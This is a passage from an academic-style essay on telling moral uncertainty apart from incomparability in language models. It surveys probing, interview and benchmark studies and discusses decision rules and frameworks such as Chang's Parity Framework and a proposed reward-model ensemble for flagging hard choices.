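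Ambiguous questions also seem to be an imperfect substitute for gaps in knowledge when training an uncertainty probe. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that inducing such gaps in a model gave better training data in 11 of 12 settings, while ambiguous questions did so in only 8.

Models may not represent uncertainty along a single direction. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes on 16 sets of questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Most of the probes' directions were nearly at right angles to one another, and a probe that worked on one set often did little better than chance on others, although probes for three sets of maths problems worked on each other's sets. A probe trained on unknown facts could therefore miss moral uncertainty that the model represents.

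### Unanswerable questions

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave two models questions paired with passages that either did or didn't answer them. They computed candidate directions at many layers and token positions by subtracting the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones. They then chose the direction that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable" when added to the activations.

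The direction classified questions well, with F1 scores (which balance missed cases against false alarms) of 75.9% to 96.4%. Adding or subtracting the direction also strongly affected behaviour. With the largest addition, the models declined to answer 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. With the largest subtraction, they declined 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively.

The researchers chose the direction for its effect on one word, so it may represent a decision to decline more than a judgment about the question. It also transferred to a dataset that includes subjective questions, philosophical questions and questions without a scientific consensus, with F1 scores of 71% to 79% after they adjusted the cutoff. That breadth helps detect questions a model shouldn't answer, but a probe can't separate uncertainty from incomparability if it responds both when nobody knows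 the answer and when there may be no answer.

### Moral judgments and conflicts

Reblitz-Richardson probed for moral dilemmas directly, using 300 scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for each of 15 pairs of conflicting values. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Probes distinguished the scenarios from matched neutral sentences with an average accuracy of 94.2%. Most of each dilemma's direction lay outside the plane defined by the directions for its two values. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself".

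The comparison doesn't support such a specific conclusion. A dilemma differs from a neutral sentence in many ways besides tension, such as mentioning suffering and rule-breaking. Many people would also think the nurse clearly did the right thing. It would be better to compare dilemmas with texts that involve the same two values but have an obvious verdict.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, measured conflict between two probes, one trained on cases about moral rules and the other on cases about consequences. If the probes give probabilities p₁ and p₂, the conflict score is

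|p₁ − p₂| × min(2|p₁ − 0.5|, 2|p₂ − 0.5|).

If the two probes give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the conflict score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If either probe gives 0.5, the score is 0. In three models, choices varied more when conflict was higher, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36. Conflict therefore accounted for only about 8% to 13% of the variation in the entropy of those choices, and harder cases may have increased both conflict and entropy.

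Two further checks weakened the result. The probes' predictions often changed when Xu and colleagues paraphrased a scenario, which suggests that the probes had partly learned the benchmark's wording. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred answer A or B, but didn't make its ethical judgments more accurate. Even a flawless conflict probe would not separate moral uncertainty from incomparability, because a model could register a conflict between rules and consequences whether it was unsure which mattered more or regarded both as reasonable grounds for choosing.

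The most convincing causal evidence concerns preferences between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a probe to predict the utilities. For Gemma-3-27B, the predictions correlated at 0.83 with the utilities of tasks on topics left out of training, higher than for a probe trained on a separate model's encoding of the text. When the researchers added the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, the first task's chance of being chosen ranged from about 1% at one extreme of steering strength to 99% at the other. A random direction had no effect. The probe predicts one number per task, so it assumes completeness and can't represent incomparability, but the same controls would suit a probe that could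 represent it.

### An experiment with smudged scorecards

A researcher could begin with non-moral cases whose labels nobody disputes. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) used a similar approach, with 100 answerable factual questions and 100 unanswerable ones about such things as invented people and future events.

Suppose Ana and Ben have played two rounds of a game. One player ranks above the other only if they score at least as well in both rounds and better in at least one, and players with identical scores tie. The scores on their cards are legible, but the names are smudged.

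| Scores on the two cards | Correct label | Would reading the names settle who ranks higher? | If Ana gains half a point in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7; 3 and 2 | One player ranks higher, but nobody can tell which | Yes | Still unknown |
| 8 and 2; 3 and 7 | Neither ranks higher and they don't tie | No | Still neither |
| 8 and 2; 8 and 2 | Exact tie | No | Ana ranks higher |

The prompts for doubt and for "neither" contain the same words and digits. Only the positions of the 7 and the 2 differ, so a classifier that counted words would do no better than chance. The researcher should also keep only prompts where the model, if forced to choose, gives "Ana" a probability close to 50%, so that the probe can't rely on the output probability.

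A probe trained on these prompts alone might learn only to detect whether one card beats the other in both rounds. So the training set needs other subjects, such as which of two sealed jars holds more coins, and pairs of goods so different that nearly all judges say neither is better overall. It should also include doubt about the standard, which is closer to moral uncertainty than doubt about a fact is. For example, the names could be legible and a single round could decide the ranking, but the organisers haven't said which.

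The researcher would train one probe for "unsure" and another for "neither", so that both can score high when a model is in a mixed state. She would test them first on non-moral subjects left out of training, then on moral cases. These could include a doctor who can't tell a cure from a poison, two strangers who differ only in name, and new dilemmas like the student's. She would need to pair each dilemma with a matched case that has the same topic, length and emotional language but a clear answer, such as a student whose mother would miss him for only a week. If the "neither" probe scores the matched cases just as high, it is responding to the language of dilemmas. She would use paraphrases to test for the fault that Xu and colleagues found.

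### Steering each direction

Steering could then test whether the model uses what the probes detect. Adding the "unsure" direction should make the model request the names more often, or give up more points to see them. Adding the "neither" direction to a tie should stop Ana's extra half point from deciding the verdict. Subtracting the "neither" direction when the cards read 8 and 2 versus 3 and 7 should make it more likely that the half point changes the verdict, even though it shouldn't under the rule.

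Ignorance can also stop a small improvement from settling a verdict, so the "unsure" direction might have that effect too. The useful result would be a "neither" direction that makes the model less responsive to small improvements without increasing its requests for more information.

The researcher should repeat these tests on moral cases, using both orders of the options and, as controls, random directions of the same length. She should measure choices and payments as well as words, since a direction that only made the model write "neither" would be weak evidence. Concrete cases are a better starting point than abstract questions about values, because in *BACH-V* (2026) steering along value directions changed judgments about concrete cases but had no significant effect on judgments about abstract value concepts.

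### Who decides the labels?

Regan or Broome could challenge the "neither" label for pairs of goods that differ in kind, just as they could for agreed moral cases. A probe trained on those pairs might detect ignorance or vagueness rather than incomparability.

The scorecards avoid part of this problem. Their rule defines "higher", so even Regan can accept that neither player ranks higher under it. The dispute returns with the moral cases, but the researcher doesn't need to settle it, because she only wants to know how the model treats the student's options. She still has no agreed label for the model's state in the moral case, so she would have to check the probe's scores against the model's behaviour, as she would with stated credences.

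The scorecard rule has a sharp boundary, so the training cases contain no vague comparisons, but a "neither" probe might still respond to vague comparisons. Adding borderline cases would help only if judges could agree that the comparisons were vague. One such case is which of two nearly bald men is balder when they differ in both the number and thickness of their hairs.

A probe might also detect only the vocabulary of dilemmas. Training on scorecards greatly reduces this risk, because a probe can't learn the words "duty" and "sacrifice" from prompts that don't contain them. If the same direction also changed how the model responded to small improvements in moral cases, vocabulary would be an unlikely explanation. Even a successful experiment wouldn't completely rule out that the model is representing what people would say about the case.

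A failure would be harder to interpret. The model might not distinguish the states, or it might represent them in a way a linear probe can't detect. It might also use one direction for games and another for morality, as Cohen and colleagues found with different kinds of factual question. Training a second probe on moral cases with stipulated rules could test that explanation, but it would bring back some of the vocabulary the scorecards removed.

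## Can a model's explanation show which state it is in?

A researcher who can't read a model's activations can still ask the model why it scored staying and going at 50 each. The answer "I don't know which duty weighs more" implies that one of them does, so something could settle the question, while "neither duty outweighs the other" implies that even someone who knew everything would not find one option better.

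Many natural answers are less definite. "There is no easy answer" fits both states. So does "it depends on what matters most to him", which could mean that the student has yet to discover the right weighting or that he may adopt any of several. A single explanation can therefore be as ambiguous as the score, but the researcher can ask follow-up questions.

### An interview with follow-ups

The answers to four questions should differ according to how the model treats the options:

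| Question | Unsure which is better | Treats them as incomparable | Treats them as exactly equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would change your mind? | A fact or argument that shows which is better | A large change to one of the options | Any improvement to either option |
| Would a slightly better version of going be better than staying? | I still don't know | Usually not | Yes |
| Would a wise and fully informed judge have to agree with you that neither is better? | No, the judge would know which is better | Yes | Yes |
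| Are the options exactly equal? | Probably not | No | Yes |

The question about the judge best separates doubt from incomparability because it rules out ignorance. The judge must know the moral arguments as well as the facts, or an unsure model could answer that the judge would be unsure too. If the model answers that wise judges would disagree, the researcher should ask whether one of them would be mistaken. An unsure model should answer yes, and a model that regards several rankings as permissible should answer no.

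A model that treats the case as vague might reject the question about the judge, since on that view the claim that one option is better is neither true nor false. A model might also be partly unsure and partly inclined towards incomparability, so the researcher should ask how confident it is in each answer.

It is best to ask each question both in a fresh conversation and in one continuous interview. A model that can see its earlier answers can stay consistent by repeating them, so compatible answers from separate conversations are better evidence of a stable state.

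The questions might also change the verdict they are supposed to explain. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from MINT Lab at the Australian National University, describes a 2023 experiment on a multiple-choice test of moral judgment. Asking a model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 4%, while having it consider counterfactuals raised accuracy by 9–16%. The question "What would change your mind?" also invites counterfactuals, so the researcher should ask for the verdict again after the interview.

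### Two interviews about Sartre's student

Suppose the researcher first stipulates that the student would reach England and do useful but unremarkable work there. This removes the doubt about whether he would get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way.

According to one model's answers, neither duty outweighs the other, and the options are not equal. Going would be better if his mother had a daughter at home to look after her, and staying would be better if going meant only filling in forms, but slightly more useful work in England would not make going better. According to the same answers, a wise and fully informed judge would agree that neither option is better. These answers are consistent with each other and with incomparability.

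A second model's explanation also begins with the claim that neither duty outweighs the other. According to the explanation, even the smallest improvement to his work in England would make going better, and even the smallest improvement to his mother's life would make staying better. The explanation also contains the claims that the options are not equal and that a wise judge would know which one is right.

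The answer about the judge contradicts the opening statement, because if neither option is better, there is no better option for the judge to know about. The answers about improvements also contradict the denial of equality. Suppose going's lead over staying ranges from L to H across the permissible weightings. Going is better only if its lead is above zero at every weighting. If any improvement to going, however small, would make going better, then L + ε > 0 for every positive ε, so L is at least 0. If any improvement to staying would make staying better, then H − ε < 0 for every positive ε, so H is at most 0. L can't exceed H, so both are 0 and the options are exactly equal.

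The researcher can find this contradiction only by asking about improvements to each option. If going's lead over the other option ranged from 0 to 3, even the smallest improvement to going would make it the better option, although the two were not equal at first.

The second model's contradictions make its opening statement poor evidence of incomparability, even though the first model used the same words. They don't show that the model is unsure, either. It may have no stable view of the case, or it may have misunderstood an unfamiliar question, as many people would.

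### How studies grade moral explanations

Most research on models' moral competence has not addressed questions like these. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. All but one examined verdicts, 33 asked models for justifications, and 27 graded the quality of the reasoning. Only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information, which is probably the survey category closest to the distinction between doubt and incomparability.

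Snoswell and colleagues also object that 52 of the papers compared models' judgments with a reference answer, although reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They propose asking whether a model stays within the range of reasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. That is a better standard for contested cases, but a model could meet it without distinguishing "I don't know" from "neither is better".

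Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and naming any further information worth seeking. In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people did these tasks for 12 published cases. For each case, the researchers took the best human answer and each model's first answer, and 590 other people compared these answers in pairs.

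No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any task. GPT-4o did better on four of the five. Its largest advantage was in identifying relevant features, at 0.33 on a log-odds scale, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answers.

In the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. Three models were now significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also worse at this but was better at naming missing information.

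The task of naming missing information does not clearly test for doubt, because the judges only had to say which answer better identified information that "might have been relevant". This rewards a long list of questions, whether or not the answers could settle the case. A model that treated the options as incomparable and said that no further information would help would probably lose to one that asked many questions. To test for doubt, the judges would also have to consider whether each respondent had explained what the missing information could settle.

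The judges might not have noticed the difference anyway. Those in the second experiment rated answers from professional moral philosophers no higher than other people's. Philosophical training may not improve answers to such cases, or people without it may not recognise the improvement.

*MoReBench* (2025) relies on experts instead. Its 53 contributors, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a language model checks whether a response meets it. The criteria cover identifying considerations, reasoning clearly, integrating the considerations logically, giving helpful guidance and avoiding harm.

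The instructions for writing criteria don't require the experts to reward a response for distinguishing doubt from incomparability. They sometimes allow a response to end by explaining the trade-offs between several valid options, mainly when the model is advising a person. A response can therefore end neutrally without specifying whether its neutrality reflects doubt or incomparability.

One published rubric covers a case in which the leader of a Himalayan expedition must choose between pressing on for the sake of medical research and turning back because a climber shows signs of altitude sickness. A response loses credit for claiming that one option is universally correct, but it gains 3 points for a clear conclusion about whether to go on or turn back and another 3 for justifying it. A response containing only the judgment that neither option was better would miss 6 of the 51 points of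 weight in the rubric. Adding a recommendation to turn back could recover those points, and a response that expressed uncertainty and then recommended turning back could earn the same ones.

In the reasoning they wrote before answering, models satisfied an average of 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harm but 47.9% of those for integrating considerations, according to the paper's table (77.5% and 41.5% in the text). The low integration score matters because a model has to explain how two duties bear on each other before it can credibly claim that neither outweighs the other.

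Even a high score wouldn't show that an explanation was sincere. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, *MoReBench* had experts write strong arguments for randomly assigned conclusions in 30 cases, and had other experts argue for the opposite conclusions. The two groups scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. This is good evidence that the criteria are fair, but it also shows that people can write equally good explanations for opposite conclusions assigned to them at random, and presumably a language model can too.

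### Reasoning about incomplete preferences stated in the prompt

An explanation is easier to check when the prompt contains everything relevant. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* includes tests in which four models read a person's ranking of single items and say which of two bundles the person prefers. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, sushi second, burgers third and tiramisu fourth. The ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers pizza with tiramisu or sushi with burgers, because the first bundle contains both her favourite and her least favourite.

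The models rarely identified cases where the ranking didn't settle which bundle was better. Across three kinds of ranking, each model answered that it couldn't decide in at most 20% of these cases. They usually chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained more than 20. They were nearly always right when the ranking did settle the question, so they had evidently understood the task.

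Two of the models, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B, also answered questions about an item that the person had never ranked. They identified the answer as unknown in 33% to 53% of these cases, compared with 0% to 2% of matched bundle comparisons. Models seem to detect missing information more easily than they detect that the available considerations don't determine an answer. If the same is true of moral cases, models will be more likely to answer "I need more information" than "neither is better", even where the second describes the options more accurately.

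The bundle test doesn't separate doubt from incomparability. Whether the person has a definite preference between the two meals or none, the correct answer is that her ranking of dishes doesn't show one. To separate the two cases, a researcher could add to half the prompts that she has tried both meals and has a favourite, and to the other half that she has thought about it at length and has no preference, but wouldn't call the meals equal. The researcher would then ask the model whether she could name a favourite if asked.

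Another part of the study comes closer to a question that has no answer even with full information. The models had to match two groups so that no two people who weren't paired together would each like the other at least as much as their assigned partner. Sometimes no such matching exists, even though the prompt gives everyone's full preferences. When GPT-5.2 was allowed to return an empty answer, it correctly did so in 97% of the larger problems that had no solution, but it also failed to return a valid matching in 93% of the larger problems that had one. The researchers conclude that models declare a problem unsolvable because it seems difficult, rather than because they have worked out that no solution exists. A model might similarly say that neither option is better whenever a moral case looks hard, so researchers need to know how often it says this when one option is clearly better.

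### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the answer. None of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models' moral justifications were faithful. *MoReBench* acknowledges that safety researchers have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its internal processes, but argues that the reasoning can still be informative on tasks that need many steps.

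Its own comparison between reasoning and final answers is inconclusive. Across 14 models, the two scores correlated at 0.47 (p = 0.08) after correcting for length and at 0.21 (p = 0.47) without the correction. Even a strong correlation would show only that models that reason well also tend to answer well. A model could score well on both while giving different reasons in each.

The bundle comparisons give more direct evidence that explanations omit assumptions. When the ranking didn't settle the question, between 70% and 100% of each model's responses applied the rule about the highest-ranked item without saying it was an assumption. At most 17% of any model's responses said so. Someone reading a response that left this out would think the person's ranking had produced the verdict, when the model had supplied the deciding rule itself. Letting the models write programs didn't help, because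 they built the same rule into the code.

Explanations can also contain information that the verdict leaves out. Sometimes the stated preferences left a pair of items open, but the model wrongly named one as preferred. In 40% of these errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reasoning included a statement that no chain of preferences connected the two items. In those cases, the explanation would have been a better guide than the answer to whether the model had detected that the preferences left the pair open.

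*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* also compared models' apparent aims with their choices. The models picked a favourite from a set of possible matchings or allocations, and another language model read their reasoning to identify the property they were selecting for, such as fairness or stability. The chosen option often lacked that property, especially when the stated preferences were incomplete or contained ties. The stated aim was therefore an unreliable guide to the choice, but the explanation could still have been faithful, since a model could aim for stability and make a mistake in checking for it.

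A model's moral explanation can change depending on whether it is written before or after the verdict. According to MINT Lab, a 2025 study by Samway and colleagues tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. Reasoning written before the verdict appealed more to duties, while explanations written afterwards appealed more to consequences. Suppose a model's reasoning before the verdict describes the student's two duties as evenly matched, which suggests incomparability or moral doubt. If its explanation afterwards cites uncertain outcomes, that suggests doubt about the facts instead. The researcher should collect both explanations and treat a mismatch as a reason to trust neither.

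### Trained hedging, the user's framing and borrowed vocabulary

A model may give a neutral explanation because its training has rewarded balance. In *MoReBench*, reasoning from Claude Opus 4.1 met 32.3% of the criteria for helpful guidance, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5 mini. *MoReBench* reports that the Claude models often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise". In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it should "provide a balanced analysis", which gives a reason for its style of writing but doesn't show how it compares the options.

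The interview's follow-up questions can expose this kind of hedging, because aiming for balance doesn't determine how to answer them. A model that is only trying to be balanced may say there are good arguments on both sides when asked about the judge, small improvements and whether the options are equal. It may say the same even when one option is clearly better.

The researcher's words may also influence the answers. A model trained to be agreeable may express doubt about which duty matters more if the researcher asks "Surely one of these duties must matter more?", but say that neither outweighs the other if the researcher remarks that some choices have no right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly went along with a question's premise when it compared unconnected items. In 30% of its wrong answers, it assumed that the prompt contained a typing error instead of rejecting the suggestion that one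 item was preferred.

Offering a neutral answer can also lead a model to overuse it. On pairs that a long chain of stated preferences settled, offering one cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 100% to 33%. A researcher should therefore run the interview with neutral wording and with leading remarks in each direction. If the model called the student's options incomparable in 80 of 100 interviews after one remark and 20 of 100 after the opposite one, its answers would depend mostly on the remark. If the figures were 80 and 75, the remarks would have very little effect.

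Vocabulary is the easiest part of an explanation to imitate. Sartre's student is a well-known example, so a model can learn that words like "incommensurable" and "radical freedom" belong in an answer about him. It could use them fluently and still say that a slightly more useful job in England would settle the choice. The researcher should leave the technical terms out of the questions, use an unfamiliar case with a similar structure, and check what the model takes its words to imply. For instance, a model that calls two duties incommensurable should be able to explain why a large enough difference in the stakes can still make one option better.

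Careful wording can't prevent a model from ever repeating answers it learned from philosophy texts. A model might have learned the whole pattern of answers in the table and be able to reproduce it for any new dilemma. Its interview answers would then be perfectly consistent, and the researcher would have to examine its behavior instead.

### What later choices would add

Snoswell and colleagues argue that justifications are valuable only if they express considerations that the speaker would treat as equally binding in similar cases. A researcher can test this by using the interview to predict the model's answers in such cases. If the first model's statements about the student reflect how it judges such cases, it should still answer "neither" when his work in England becomes slightly more useful, choose going when his mother has a daughter at home, and choose staying when he would only fill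 in forms. It should also give up little to learn which option is better. The researcher should test these predictions in fresh conversations that don't mention the interview, and should offer "neither is better" as an answer.

If an explanation unrelated to the model's choices had a 50% chance of getting each of ten predictions right, it would have about a 1% chance (11 ÷ 1,024) of getting at least nine right. But many predictions are easier than that. For example, almost any model would choose going if staying did nothing for the student's mother. The useful predictions are about cases where an unsure model should respond differently from one that treats the options as incomparable.

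The researcher should also check whether another model's interview predicts the model's choices equally well. If it does, the explanation may describe what models generally say and do in such cases. If the model's own interview is clearly more accurate, it probably contains some information specific to that model.

Earlier results give reason to expect some failures. MINT Lab reports that in a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the values the models endorsed in the abstract explained only 1–10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17–38% for people. In another 2024 study, leading models were consistent only 60–80% of the time when researchers reworded the same dilemma. We can't expect an explanation to predict choices that change with the wording, so the researcher needs to measure that instability first. Newer models may well do better, since Smolin and Wilder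 found that highly capable models' answers to factual questions were fairly coherent.

To tell doubt from incomparability by choices alone, a researcher must assume how the model decides. If the predictions succeeded, they would also reduce the need for that assumption. In an interview, the model might state that it follows expected value when it is unsure, and that it doesn't treat a small improvement as decisive when options are incomparable. The researcher could test the first rule on factual questions and the second on cases with stipulated weightings, then use any rule that passed to interpret the model's moral choices.

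Training could still have produced both the explanation and the choices that match it. This would be a serious objection to a claim that the model has an inner experience of being torn. It matters much less if a belief is a stable pattern across a model's answers, because a model trained to give the right explanations, respond correctly to improvements and decline useless advice would have that pattern.

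## What should a model report and do in each case?

A model that is unsure which option is better should try to find out, as long as avoiding a mistake is worth the time and effort. If it has good grounds for treating the options as incomparable, inquiry won't show that one is better, and someone has to choose without a ranking.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

An unsure model can ask for missing facts, look for arguments on each side, or check how a principle handles clearer cases. When it has to stop, it needs a rule for choosing while still in doubt. The best-known rule weights each moral theory by the model's credence in it:

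expected choiceworthiness of A = Σᵢ Cᵢ × Vᵢ(A),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Vᵢ(A) is how strongly that theory favours option A.

Suppose a model advising Sartre's student has 40% credence in a theory that scores going at 100 and staying at 0. It has 30% credence in each of two other theories that score going at 40 and staying at 60. Going has an expected score of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64, and staying has 0.6 × 60 = 36. But if the model chose the option most likely to be better, it would choose staying, because it has 60% credence that staying is better.

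*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the weighted rule against the rival rules of following one's favourite theory and of choosing the option most likely to be right. Both rivals ignore how much is at stake according to the other theories. In the example, two theories slightly favour staying and one strongly favours going.

The weighted rule has its own difficulties. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that the right method depends on whether the theories only rank options, also measure the differences between them, or measure those differences on a shared scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem that a theory that forbids killing an innocent person whatever the benefit may not assign a number to a tiny risk of doing so. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the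 rule can also be fanatical, because a theory with very low credence can dominate the result. If the model gave 1% credence to a theory that scored going 10,000 points below the alternative, that theory alone would reverse the verdict. A model that advises strangers therefore has some reason to prefer an option that is acceptable on most theories, even if another option has a higher expected score.

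### Acting when neither option is better

Wang says an AI system that has identified a hard choice could hand it to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve it. He uses "resolve" to mean deliberating until one comes to prefer an option, without learning anything new about the options. People do this by rethinking their priorities. He knows of no technology that lets an AI system do anything comparable, since even self-modifying systems follow learning rules that people designed for their own purposes.

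Building such a system would be risky, because it might adopt aims that conflict with ours and its decisions would be harder to interpret. One reason to try is accountability, since a random pick doesn't come from the system's own values and it is hard to hold the system responsible for it. But Wang admits that most philosophers seem to doubt that AI systems can be accountable.

The remaining responses are handing the choice over and picking. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, holds that two options being on a par never makes it permissible to flip a coin between them. She allows a coin flip under uncertainty, strict incomparability or vagueness. She compares uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes. But if someone can open the boxes with little effort, or already has reason to think that one is better, flipping a coin wastes that advantage.

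Wang thinks picking is fine for some hard choices, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but inappropriate for the student's. His view is more plausible, because the importance of a choice seems to be what makes a coin flip objectionable. For a decision about the user's own life, a model should normally lay out what favours each option and leave the choice to the user, though it could offer to pick a holiday destination.

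### What each mix-up costs

Suppose the student's options are incomparable, but the model he consults treats the case as uncertain. He gets questions about the Spanish camps, his mother's health and his skills, then a recommendation to read more. He puts off the decision, which in practice means staying. If the model instead reports a score of 51 for going and 50 for staying, he may leave his mother because of a meaningless one-point difference.

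Suppose one option is better, but the model tells the user that neither is. He then has no reason to keep thinking, and he may choose the worse option when one more argument would have convinced him that the other was better. Sartre's advice to his student to choose freely carried the same risk.

Mistakes add up when a system decides automatically. Suppose a liver allocation system must choose between a sicker patient far away and a less sick patient near the donor hospital in 1,000 close cases a year. If there is a right way to weigh urgency against distance but nobody knows it, a system that treats the patients as incomparable and picks at random will choose wrongly about 500 times. A review might find the right weight, but nobody will have a reason to commission one if the records list these cases as having no better answer.

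If several weights are equally reasonable, a system that treats the cases as doubtful might delay each offer for a review that can't find a single correct weight, while the liver deteriorates. Or it might average the weights, find the distant patient ahead by 0.1 points in every case, and give all 1,000 livers to distant patients. The hospital might be entitled to adopt that rule, but it would be presenting a policy as a finding, so the nearby patients wouldn't know there was a policy to contest.

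### Chang's Parity Framework

Chang argues that if machines are to share our values and make choices for us, they should face hard choices too. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, develops this idea into the Parity Framework, which asks developers to change three things:

- **Inputs.** A system should work with judgments of value, such as how productive a job candidate is, and not with stand-ins for them. Amazon once built a recruiting tool that looked for people who resembled its past successful hires. Most of those were men, and the tool marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess club.
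- **Scope.** Developers should build small systems for situations in which the same values matter. A factory manager and a philosophy professor need different qualities.
- **Outputs.** A system that can choose A, choose B or recommend a coin flip needs a fourth answer, that the choice is hard.

Her main example is a factory's hiring system that finds its two leading candidates on a par. Arun is very productive but a poor problem-solver and not much of a team player. Bing is less productive but creative and excellent in a team. The system flags the choice, and the hiring committee reviews both files. If the committee commits to productivity on the firm's behalf, the system raises the importance of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead and applies the new standard to later candidates. If the committee "drifts", choosing Arun for good reasons without deciding that productivity matters more,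 the system records the choice but still treats the pair as a hard case.

The commitment has to be real, because if the committee only pretends to commit, the system will rank candidates whom the committee still regards as on a par. For the same reason, Chang thinks that even a perfect prediction of the committee's commitment couldn't replace it. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, her team is testing these ideas in a one-year project with simplified "toy" models and prototyping an app to help people work through their own hard choices.

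Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that commitments solve the problem for robots. If designers program a robot always to prefer P to R, it no longer faces a hard choice between those two, but it may face one between P and a slightly better R. They also question whether designers have the authority to commit for anyone else. The first objection shows that hard choices will keep arising, which Chang accepts. The Parity Framework largely avoids the second, because a hiring committee can plausibly speak for its firm.

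A more practical worry is that a committee that has already read both files can favour one candidate by committing to whichever quality that candidate has. Having to apply the new standard to later candidates discourages this, but Bing would still have lost under a standard that didn't exist when the two applied.

### Why conflicts of values leave more to people

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) gives a different reason for leaving hard choices to people. Because truths about geography fit together (if Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris), a language model can in principle use some of them to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. If values conflict irreducibly, truths about what we ought to do don't fit together in this way. Two of them can conflict without either being mistaken, so someone has to judge which value matters more in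 the case at hand.

The model Kaleido scores how relevant various values are to a situation, but its developers trained it on text from GPT-4, so its scores reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention each value. Queloz thinks that even if a model reliably tracked its user's values, the user would still have to decide what to do. He argues that less systematicity means more human agency. Sartre's student would still have to ask himself "What should I do?" and answer by what was most important to him. On Chang's account he would create a reason by committing, whereas Queloz thinks he might discover something about himself.

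He grants that people would have to ask this question even if all values were compatible, so conflict between values adds to the person's role rather than creating it. The argument is strongest for choices about one's own life. It gives less reason to let a surgeon allocate livers by what matters most to her, since patients can fairly ask for a rule that doesn't depend on which surgeon is on duty.

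### Wang's three problems and the limits of hand-over

Wang complains that Chang doesn't explain what goes wrong if machines can't identify hard choices. He describes three problems of his own.

The blockage problem is that if no exact set of weights is correct, developers can't align a system with several values by giving it one. For example, nothing in our values seems to require weighting efficiency and fairness exactly 50:50. Only a few moral theories, such as pure utilitarianism, escape this problem. The untrustworthiness problem is that people may distrust a decision-maker that never finds a choice hard, just as we would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had chosen easily. The unreliability problem is that a system trained on people's choices can learn arbitrary picks as if they were preferences.

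Blockage is the most serious of the three, and untrustworthiness is the least serious, because a system could win trust just by imitating hesitation. Wang also concedes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without requiring it to identify the hard ones. He thinks the problem is more pressing with AI because AI systems are more general and people supervise them less directly.

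Wang would concentrate on returning hard choices to people when the decisions are infrequent or don't have to be fast, rather than returning all of them. He expects constant hand-over to cause trouble in self-driving cars, algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. Chang accepts that her approach may be too slow for some uses, and concludes that a field full of hard cases is less suitable for AI. The two could agree about hiring, since those decisions can wait for a committee. Chang's principle counts against automating driving, while Wang leaves developers and users to weigh the disadvantages.

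### An ensemble that flags hard choices

The ensemble of reward models that Wang proposes, but hasn't built, would identify hard choices in four steps:

1. Score each option on every objective.
2. Build several reward models, each with its own exact weights, to represent the range of permissible trade-offs.
3. Have each reward model compare the options.
4. If all of them favour the same option, the system prefers it. If they all tie, it is indifferent. If they conflict, it flags a hard choice.

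Suppose Arun scores 9 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, and Bing scores 5 and 8. Two more candidates apply: Anil, who scores 9.2 and 4, and Asha, who scores 9 and 7. Three reward models give productivity weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and each gives teamwork the remaining weight.

| Comparison | Lead at 0.4 | Lead at 0.5 | Lead at 0.6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun over Bing | −0.80 | 0 | +0.80 | Hard choice |
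| Anil over Bing | −0.72 | +0.10 | +0.92 | Hard choice |
| Anil over Arun | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.12 | Choose Anil |
| Asha over Bing | +1.00 | +1.50 | +2.00 | Choose Asha |

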